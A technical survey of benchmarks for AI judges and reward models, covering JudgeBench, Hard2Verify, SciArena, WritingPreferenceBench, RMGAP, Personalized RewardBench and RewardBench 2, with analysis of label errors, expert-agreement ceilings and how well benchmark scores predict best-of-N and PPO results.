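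JudgeBench can no longer rank the best reasoning judges. The difference between scores of 94.7 and 93.1 percent is about six pairs, and some of the labels are doubtful. Jev and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 pairs, and Jev matched the answer key on nine of them. A member of the research team examined the disputed pairs without seeing the labels or verdicts, and sided with GPT-6 on 57, sided with Jev on one, and reached no decision on 11. At least eight of the nine labels that Jev matched are therefore wrong or hard to confirm, which is enough to change a score by more than 2 points.

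JudgeBench still separates judges that reason from those that don't, and it reveals weaknesses in reward models that easier tests miss. The Skywork-V2 model in the table scored 94.0 percent on a sample of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, slightly above GPT-6's 92.5 percent, but it scored 22 points below GPT-6 on JudgeBench. The model is not the strongest in its series, so the best scalar reward models may do better.

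Scalar models have improved on coding since 2024, when most scored at chance. The reward models that Miao and colleagues built on Qwen3 scored between 62 and 81 percent on it. The coding category has only 42 pairs, so each result has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Rankings on the full set are more stable. When Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge category from 154 to 770 pairs, the scores of six judges changed by up to about 4 points, but their order stayed the same.

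The pairs made by Claude also remain useful for evaluating weaker judges. Four of the strongest decision models scored 74 to 78 percent on them, compared with 81 to 85 percent on GPT-4o's pairs. The Claude pairs were no harder for GPT-6, which scored 94.7 percent on the 170 that Li and colleagues held out for testing.

High scores may also partly reflect exposure to the test. ScalerLab, which hosts the public dataset, last updated it in October 2024, so newer models may have seen the questions or the pairs in training. LiveBench was designed to limit this problem by releasing new questions regularly, but JudgeBench uses a fixed copy of LiveBench's questions. Rerunning the pipeline on new questions, with a current model as the generator, would address both the possible exposure and the test being too easy for the best judges.

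## Comparisons that need an expert and have no answer key

JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys, but short stories, surveys of recent research and new mathematical proofs have none, so benchmarks for these tasks rely on expert judgment. This makes a low score harder to interpret. A judge may score near chance because it lacks the skill to tell which response is better, because the experts disagree too often for any judge to do much better, or because the experts share a taste that the judge's training never covered.

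These explanations lead to different predictions. If the judge lacks skill, more reasoning or a stronger base model should help. If the experts disagree with each other, another expert will also have trouble predicting the labels. If the judge's taste differs from the experts', its verdicts may be stable but different from theirs, and training on similar preferences should help.

### Checking mathematical proofs

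Mathematics provides the clearest example of judgments that require expert skill. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and each solution went through three rounds of review. A step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as incorrect.

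The main metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps a verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. Accepting every step or guessing at random scores 50 percent. The table gives results in percent.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
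| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored near chance because it accepted almost every step. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain its score. Pandit and colleagues give no agreement rate, but GPT-5 could not have scored 86.5 percent if the labels were mostly arbitrary.

Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer also improved its results considerably. When it judged quickly, a majority vote over as many as 16 verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict, apparently because the verdicts shared the same mistakes.

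The process reward model may also have scored low because such models usually learn whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, whereas the annotators required each step to be sufficiently justified as well. The model scored 37.3 at finding the first error in a solution on Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test with easier problems that mostly have short answers.

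Pandit and colleagues also suggest that verifying is easier than solving, because models labeled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, because a model that accepted every step would get the same share right on both tasks. Any ability to detect errors would therefore tend to raise the share it gets right when verifying.

Newer models are much better at finding wrong steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90 percent of the wrong steps, far more than GPT-4.1's 14.1 percent. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 78.7 percent, because repeated runs also add false alarms.

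They also had the model rewrite each proof as a set of short, self-contained parts and check each part separately. On the competition problems, this method caught about as many errors as checking the whole proof, with fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, it caught substantially more errors than checking the whole proof. A model that can check short arguments therefore still has difficulty with long ones.

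### How expert disagreement limits accuracy

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experts agree, which lets us estimate the highest score a judge could reach. On its platform, a researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, and two randomly chosen models answer it using the same retrieved passages. The platform removes formatting differences before the researcher votes. In the first phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast 20,832 votes.

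The benchmark for AI judges contains 2,000 of the platform's pairs, 500 from each of four disciplines. It has no ties, so chance is 50 percent. The best judge, o3, matched the researcher's vote 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 57.5 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. The study did not test scalar or generative reward models. When a second expert in a closely related field judged 400 of the pairs, the two experts agreed on 82 percent. Experts who judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later repeated their verdict 94 percent of the time.

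It is tempting to treat 82 percent as the ceiling, but the true ceiling may be higher. Suppose one response in every pair is really better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 0.82 gives q = 0.9. A perfect judge would then match a single expert's vote 90 percent of the time, which is more often than another expert would. If a judge picks the better response with probability a, its measured accuracy is

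0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

For o3's score of 65.1 percent, a is about 69 percent. Expert error therefore makes o3 look about 4 points worse than it is.

The same agreement rate could also arise if experts always agreed on 64 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the other 36 percent. Two experts would then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the split ones, or 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. No judge could beat 50 percent on the split pairs, so the highest possible score would be 82 percent. In that case, o3 would be right on about 74 percent of the clear pairs.

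If experts make independent mistakes, labeling each pair by a majority vote of three raises the ceiling from 90 to 97 percent. More votes don't help when experts are evenly split, because the majority is then as arbitrary as a single vote.

Under either assumption, disagreement accounts for at most 18 of the 35 points that separate o3 from a perfect score. It may account for less, because the second experts could probably also vote for a tie. If they had only two equally common options, 82 percent agreement would give a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.64, but the reported kappa is 0.76. Agreement on pairs with a clear winner may therefore have been higher than 82 percent.

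The rest of the gap could exist because the judges lack skill or because their taste differs from the researchers', and the data are not enough to tell which. The judges may also have lacked information. Researchers preferred answers whose citations supported the claims, but the judges saw only the question and the two answers, so they could not check the cited papers.

### When the ceiling is low

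Experts agree much less when a decision depends on values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 clinical cases that required a choice between competing priorities. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38 to 82 percent, and the overall kappa was 0.244. If each case had two equally popular options, that kappa would mean an average agreement of 62 percent. By the reasoning above, the ceiling for predicting one physician's choice would then be between 62 and 75 percent, so a score of 65 percent could be close to the best possible.

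Disagreement between people may also explain some of the low scores on code edits. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 500 choices between two responses for each of three uses of AI in programming. Developers made most of these choices during their own work. To measure human agreement, the researchers compared the majority verdict of other annotators with the developer's choice on 30 examples of each use. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for AI judges include only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first.

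| Scorer | Code completion | Code edits | Coding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 83.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Best AI judge in each column | 68.1 | 56.1 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 62.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, scalar | 60.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| PairRM, small reward model | 50.6 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in every cell. The AI judges' figures are inflated because they exclude pairs on which a judge gave contradictory answers. The best result in chat covers only about a third of the pairs.

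With 30 examples, the human figure for edits has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points, so the ceiling could be close to the best judge's score or far above it. The annotators also lacked some of the developer's knowledge of the project, so low agreement may mean that the choice depended on information only the developer had. On completions, the human figure is high enough that disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

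### Judges compared with clinicians and lawyers

Some AI judges now agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82 percent of the time on one set of diagnostic cases, while physicians agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. As in the SciArena example, a judge can exceed the rate of agreement between experts by following the consensus more reliably than individual experts do. But no single base model matched the physicians on all five tasks in the study.

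An average agreement rate can also hide errors that mostly go in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 responses. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 and too strict on one. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians, so a larger panel of AI judges would not have corrected the error.

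Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor their own model's answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment* found no systematic self-preference in three frontier judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its ranking of AI models correlated at −0.2 with the specialists' ranking. The AI judges and specialists in that study generally agreed on the best model but not on the order of the others.

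There is less evidence from law. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) found that lawyers clearly preferred GPT-4.1 mini's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, while an AI judge detected no significant difference. The study doesn't show whether the judge missed legal errors or used different criteria from the lawyers.

### Creative writing and unfamiliar taste

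Creative writing is the most likely case of unfamiliar taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the two responses' scores differed by at least one point, and there was no obvious confound such as a large difference in length.

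The agreement rule is weaker than it sounds, because when three people each choose between two responses, at least two always agree. The rule can exclude a pair only when some annotators give equal scores. Ying and colleagues do not report a raw agreement rate, so the ceiling on accuracy is uncertain. The length control also seems incomplete, because the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for the chosen English responses as for the rejected ones.

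The table shows accuracy in percent, with chance at 50.

| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
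| Doubao-1.5-Pro | AI judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| o3, high effort | AI judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The four scalar models averaged 52.7 percent over the two languages. This average is slightly uncertain because two of the models have identical English results in every genre, probably through a copying error. Ying and colleagues contrast the average with 81.8 percent for generative reward models, but 81.8 percent is one model's English score, and the three generative models average about 65 percent over both languages. The paper's discussion gives 62.5 percent as the best result for a model tested in both languages, which contradicts the paper's results for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

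Newer judges have also scored low. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of 263 of these pairs and averaged the results over both orders. GLM-5.1 scored 59.1 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4, Kimi K2.6 55.9 and GPT-5.2 52.7. These judges are less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't show how GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. But they show no clear improvement on these comparisons to match the progress models made on proofs between 2025 and early 2026.

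Some judges have steady preferences that differ from the annotators'. Kimi K2.6 contradicted itself on 10.6 percent of the pairs when the order changed, but its consistent verdicts, excluding ties, matched the annotators' only about 57 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a similar average, but it contradicted itself on 62 percent of the pairs, and its consistent verdicts matched the annotators' about 72 percent of the time.

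Scores well below chance also suggest that a model's taste differs from the annotators'. On the Chinese pairs, o3 chose the annotators' preferred response 42 percent of the time, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing. The largest differences between genres are less informative because some genres have very few pairs. For example, one scalar model's score of 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry is two correct answers out of 11.

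### Seeing the same qualities but weighing them differently

People can also agree about the qualities of two responses and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on 92 percent of comparisons of specific attributes but on only 62 percent of overall preferences. Most of the cases in that sample involved disagreement, so the 62 percent figure is not typical, but the contrast suggests that the raters differed mainly in how they weighted the attributes. *LitReview Arena* (2026) records expert verdicts on several dimensions of literature reviews, which could help researchers distinguish disagreements about attributes from disagreements about how to weight them.

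Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. They had a language model compare each pair of responses on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how strongly each quality predicted the developers' choices and the judges' choices. The weights for developers and judges differed significantly on eight qualities. In completions, judges gave more weight than developers to functional logic and less to explicit, readable code. In chat, judges gave more weight to explanations, and developers to details specific to their problem. These estimates depend on the language model's comparisons, but they suggest that differences in taste are part of the explanation.

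If a judge's taste is the problem, training on the right preferences should help. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7 percent for a generative reward model trained on writing preferences, compared with about 78 percent for the best scalar-type models and 73.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *LitBench* (2025) reports that scalar reward models trained on Reddit readers' preferences between stories beat untrained judges, but the LitBench reward model disagreed with people about 40 percent of the time on newly generated stories. Reddit readers are also not expert annotators, so training on their preferences may not raise accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench.

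### Where more reasoning helps

The benefit of reasoning differs sharply between these tasks. The table compares models with less and more reasoning. Proof results are the harmonic mean of the acceptance and rejection rates described above, and the other results are accuracy. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Model and change | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof steps | gpt-oss-120B, low to high effort | 61.5 | 74.6 |
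| Scientific answers | GPT-5, medium to high effort | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| Scientific answers | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Creative writing | Qwen3-32B, thinking off to on | 61.6 | 63.9 |
| Insight in medical reviews | Qwen3-32B, thinking off to on | 56.7 | 54.4 |

Only the proof checkers improved by more than a few points. A proof contains the evidence a judge needs, and reasoning gives the judge time to work through it. Extra reasoning can't supply a paper that the judge hasn't read or reveal how much originality a particular group of readers wants.

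Generative reward models show the same limit. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 44.7 percent on WritingPreferenceBench for RRM-7B. This score is probably for the Chinese pairs, because the model's genre scores fit the sizes of the Chinese genres. Since RRM-7B also reasons before judging, written reasoning alone can't explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's much higher score.

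Explicit criteria sometimes help more. When Chen and colleagues gave judges a task-specific rubric, average accuracy on one set of research reports rose from 54.8 to 70.8 percent. The judges evidently had some of the necessary skill but had been applying the wrong standard. Without a rubric, they could mistake broad coverage for a good answer. For example, Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a 12,000-token chemistry report that spent only a few sentences on the user's problem, while the human score was 5.87. On creative writing, rubrics left average accuracy almost unchanged at about 58 percent.

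## RMGAP: when the standard of a good answer changes

A user's request, like a rubric, can change what counts as a good answer. A lawyer and a teenager who ask what armed robbery is need different answers, even if both answers are correct. *RMGAP*, a benchmark that Yangyang Zhou and Yi-Chen Li published in May 2026, tests whether reward models adjust to such differences. It keeps the responses the same and changes the request so that a different response is best each time. The right choice therefore depends on style, which was a distraction in RM-Bench.

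### How Zhou and Li built the items

Zhou and Li filtered existing prompt collections down to 3,371 questions, including math problems, programming tasks and harmless questions that sound dangerous. They turned these into items in three steps:

1. For each question, an algorithm picks four style profiles. A profile sets one of five levels for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two profiles must differ by at least 8 levels in total. A language model then writes a response to fit each profile.
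2. A language model reads all four responses and writes a request for each one that makes it the best choice. Its instructions are to describe a user or situation without naming the style.
3. A language model paraphrases each request twice, which gives 12 prompts per item.

Zhou and Li held correctness fixed in math and code by checking final answers symbolically and running the programs against tests. In all domains, two language models rated whether the four responses agreed in substance, and a third decided when they disagreed. The benchmark has 1,097 items: 397 chat, 253 writing, 225 reasoning and 222 safety.

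One safety item asks for a definition of armed robbery:

| Response | Request it should win |
|---|---|
| Very formal, terse and strictly objective | A precise definition for documents in a criminal case |
| Casual, long and opinionated | An explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop |
| Informal, medium length and loosely organized | Just the basics, for someone who has never heard of it |
| Very formal, long and balanced | A detailed legal analysis, including offenders' usual methods |

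A reward model has to score the first response highest for the first request, the second highest for the second, and so on. Some of these labels are debatable. Someone drafting court documents might prefer the fourth response, which lists the elements of the offense. That response also covers little of offenders' usual methods, which the fourth request calls for. The second and fourth profiles differ by only 6 levels, below the stated minimum. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand but report no rate of human agreement, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

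### Three measures and their chance levels

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons between the intended response and one of the other three in which the intended response scores higher. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which it scores higher than all three. Random scoring would give 50 percent for pairwise accuracy and 25 percent for best-of-N. Consistency is the share of requests for which all three phrasings produce the same ranking of the four responses. There are 24 possible rankings, so three random rankings would match (1/24)² of the time, or about 0.17 percent.

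Each response is the intended one for a quarter of the prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore performs exactly at chance, 50 percent pairwise and 25 percent best-of-N, whatever style it prefers, and its consistency is 100 percent.

Suppose that, for each pair of responses, a model either switches its preference correctly when the request changes or keeps the same preference. If it switches on a share s of the pairs, its pairwise accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. An accuracy of 70 percent then means that the model switched on 40 percent of the pairs and kept the same preference on the other 60 percent.

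### Results for 24 reward models

The table shows results, in percent, for a selection of the 24 models and scoring methods. Zhou and Li class the prompted language models as generative reward models, although these models are instructed to give a verdict without written reasoning.

| Scorer | Pairwise | Best-of-N | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
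| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of "yes, a good response" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, grades each from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ranks all four | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |

The two best scores, 69.97 percent pairwise and 49.27 percent best-of-N, belong to different models. A model that was right on 70 percent of independent comparisons would get three in a row right only 34 percent of the time, so the lower best-of-N score doesn't reveal a separate weakness in picking the best answer.

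Reasoning was the hardest domain for most scalar models. The Skywork model scored 65.9 percent there, compared with 73.2 percent on safety. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. Most of the prompted models did worst on writing, where responses average 1,454 tokens.

Scores from the grading method are low partly because whole-number grades often tie, and a tie counts as an error. This probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B scored 30 percent on pairwise comparisons with this method.

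A scorer with no reward training did surprisingly well. It resembles the perplexity baseline in GENIES, except that each token counts 7 percent less than the one before, so almost all the weight falls on the first 60 or so. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 61.3 percent on pairwise comparisons, close to the 61.9 percent of InternLM2's 7B scalar reward model. Apparently, the opening words of a response are often enough to tell whether its tone suits the request.

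### Accuracy against consistency

Zhou and Li describe a tension between accuracy and consistency. Some tension is unavoidable, because a model that responds to what a user wants may also respond to how the user phrases it, while a model that hardly responds to the request can easily be consistent. The two DPO models Zhou and Li tested had pairwise accuracies of only 54.5 and 55.4 percent, but their consistency was 56 and 59 percent, about the same as the Skywork model's.

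Scalar models combined the two better than the prompted models did. Rewording a request usually shifts a scalar model's scores a little, so the ranking changes only where two scores are close. A model that writes out a ranking has to choose among 24 possible orders in one step, which Zhou and Li blame for its instability.

The measure also exaggerates this instability. It compares the full ranking, including the order of the three unsuitable responses, which the request doesn't determine. A model that always picked the right winner and ordered the rest at random would have a consistency of (1/6)², or 2.8 percent. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each ranking, so a preference for certain positions would look like sensitivity to wording. A fairer test would present the responses in the same order each time and check only whether the winner changes.

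The prompts put these models at a further disadvantage because they include relevance, accuracy and helpfulness as criteria, but not whether the response suits the reader. The results therefore show that scalar models are more stable than language models prompted this way, but not that they are more stable than generative reward models that reason before judging.

### Criteria taken from users' posts

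Language models invented the users in RMGAP. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead took its questions and criteria from LaMP-QA, a dataset of users' questions and their earlier posts. For each question, LaMP-QA lists about five aspects that the user wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, both with access to ten of the user's earlier posts. It was told to cover the listed aspects in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one. This produced 2,830 pairs about arts, lifestyle and society.

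In one example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor, and one of the listed aspects is communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and a change of direction. The rejected answer discusses the change of direction but neglects the conversation.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
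|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2 7B, scalar | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, scalar | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |

These scorers were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user, so they could not have adapted to personal criteria. Their accuracy instead reflects how far those criteria overlap with general quality. In the PhD example, an answer that leaves out the supervisor also fails to address the question. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0. These ratings contradict Ma and colleagues' claim that the answers differ only in how well they fit the user.

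When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of aspects, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 percent, so applying the criteria was easy and inferring them was the hard part. Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt lowered the average accuracy of standard reward models. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the aspects from those posts. When the reward models received these predictions, their accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any user information.

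### Missing training data or poor generalization?

Low scores on these tests may reflect a gap in training data rather than poor generalization. Most preference data never includes the same two responses with opposite labels, so a reward model can fit it by learning which responses are good in general, without learning to apply a stated preference. This objection is strongest when the input includes a user's earlier posts, which ordinary reward models never see in training, and weaker for RMGAP, where the preference is part of an ordinary request.

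Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of good responses to the same prompt, along with two criteria that favor different responses. In other versions, a scenario that implies the criterion replaces it. Without a criterion or scenario, accuracy was about 50 percent. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model with no special training, reached 86.7 percent when given explicit criteria and 74.9 percent when given scenarios. Ordinary preference training can therefore teach a scalar model to use a stated preference, though less reliably when the preference is only implied.

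The same model scored 50.0 percent on RMGAP, which may indicate a fault in the evaluation. One scalar model in RMGAP, presumably this one, was only 0.6 percent consistent. A model that ignored the request would have been perfectly consistent, so this model's scores look more like noise.

Pitis and colleagues then trained RM-Mistral-7B on about 20,000 of their examples and 13,000 ordinary pairs. On Multifaceted Bench, a separate test in which a system prompt states the preference, accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.7 percent. It reached 86.3 percent when the training mixture also included data of the same type as the test. If 86.3 percent approximates what the model can achieve when trained for this test, training on other stated preferences closed 59 percent of the gap between the original accuracy and that level. This suggests that missing data explains much of the original failure, but not all.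 The estimate is rough because the final mixture was also larger and more varied.

The trained model still handled unusual criteria poorly. When told to rate bad responses higher, it chose the response that users normally preferred on 52 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs. A model that followed the instructions would have chosen that response much less often.

The training method also affects how well a reward model applies new principles. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model on 150 stated principles, such as avoiding jargon, and tested it on 50 others. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 71.3 to 81.9 percent, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead lowered it to 62.3 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to memorization. Three scalar models without this training scored between 63 and 71 percent.

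Even training data in the right format may not be enough. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small scalar models to predict a user's choice from that user's past choices, included in the prompt. On a dataset with two conflicting kinds of user, accuracy was 97 to 99.8 percent on the training data but only 52 to 53 percent on test data. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the past choices, the models kept 86 percent of their initially correct predictions. The models had learned to rely on something in the examples other than which response the user preferred.

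Wang, Zhao and colleagues got much better results by using each past choice to update some of the model's weights. The update raises the scores of responses like the chosen one and lowers the scores of responses like the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses the effect. Test accuracy on the same dataset rose to about 75 percent. However, the models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of examples in the prompt.

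### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A direct test would withhold one kind of criterion from training. A researcher could start with one pretrained model and train three reward models from it, using the same method and number of pairs:

- The control model learns from ordinary preference pairs.
- The transfer model learns from pairs whose labels reverse with the request, covering criteria such as formality and conciseness but never technicality.
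- The target-tuned model learns from reversing pairs about technicality.

All three models would judge new pairs of answers that differ only in how technical they are. If the transfer model came close to the target-tuned one and the control did not, missing training data would explain the control's low score. If the transfer model did no better than the control while the target-tuned model did well, the transfer model would have failed to generalize. If all three did badly, the cause might be a base model that lacks the necessary skill, an unsuitable training method or unreliable labels.

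The existing studies don't separate criteria this cleanly. Yu and colleagues drew their training and test principles from the same pool of 200, and Pitis and colleagues trained on criteria from about 40 categories that may overlap with the test. RMGAP's profiles would be a useful starting point, but the experiment would need new responses because RMGAP's usually differ in several ways at once.

Human labels would also make the result more convincing. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Its principles include avoiding repetition and avoiding irrelevant information, so a researcher could withhold one of these from training and test on its pairs.

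## RewardBench 2: does a benchmark score predict results in use?

Developers want a reward model that picks good responses or trains a good policy. Testing this directly can take a full training run for every candidate, so they usually choose by benchmark score instead. In June 2025, researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark meant for this purpose. In the accompanying paper, they also check how well its scores predict results in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

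### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent are unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot, whereas the first RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the good one highest. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time in these domains. The table gives results in percent for a scalar reward model and an AI judge.

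| Domain | Prompts | What the scorer has to do | Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Notice factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer a suitable refusal | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject answers to a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
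| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The researchers checked every math and safety example by hand. They checked the factuality examples mainly with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dropped the roughly 30 percent on which the models disagreed. This removes doubtful labels, but probably also some of the subtlest errors.

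The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It gets extra credit if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose red scores 5.0, green 4.2, violet 3.5 and brown 2.6. All three right answers score above brown, but the gap between violet and brown is 0.9 and the spread from red to violet is 1.5, so the model doesn't get the extra credit. In training, such a model would reward a policy more for switching from violet to red than for correcting brown to violet.

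### Comparing scores from different studies

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format, because the good response has to score higher than three others instead of one.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converted RewardBench 2 to pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90.1 percent of the pairs, compared with 79.5 percent in the original format, but the two figures come from studies that used different judging prompts.

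Some scores reported in 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with those in the original paper, where the highest is 84.1 percent, from the Skywork-V2 model. Lai and colleagues report 93.4 percent for a version of GPT-5 and 92.0 percent for their own 14-billion-parameter generative reward model, but they tested both on pairs of responses. *Beyond Rubrics* keeps the original four responses but drops the ties domain and sets aside 500 other examples to develop its method. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses all six domains and reports 74.4 percent for its best model, which has 32 billion parameters. None of these results shows that a newer reward model has beaten 84.1 percent in the original format.

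### Best-of-N sampling

For the best-of-N test, the researchers used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on example responses. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test score of its selected responses was 0.87.

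Scores on individual domains also helped predict results. Math scores were especially good at predicting results on mathematics and coding, so a developer who wants a reward model for selecting programs has reason to check the math score before the overall average.

Two choices probably raised the correlation. The 113 reward models covered a very wide range of quality, which makes any relationship easier to detect. The researchers also tried stronger policies but rejected them because too many of the policies' 16 responses were correct, which left a reward model little to choose between. A developer with a strong policy and several good reward models may find the score less useful.

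### Reinforcement learning

The researchers also trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 percent on nine tasks. The table shows scores from seven of the runs, in percent. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

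| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
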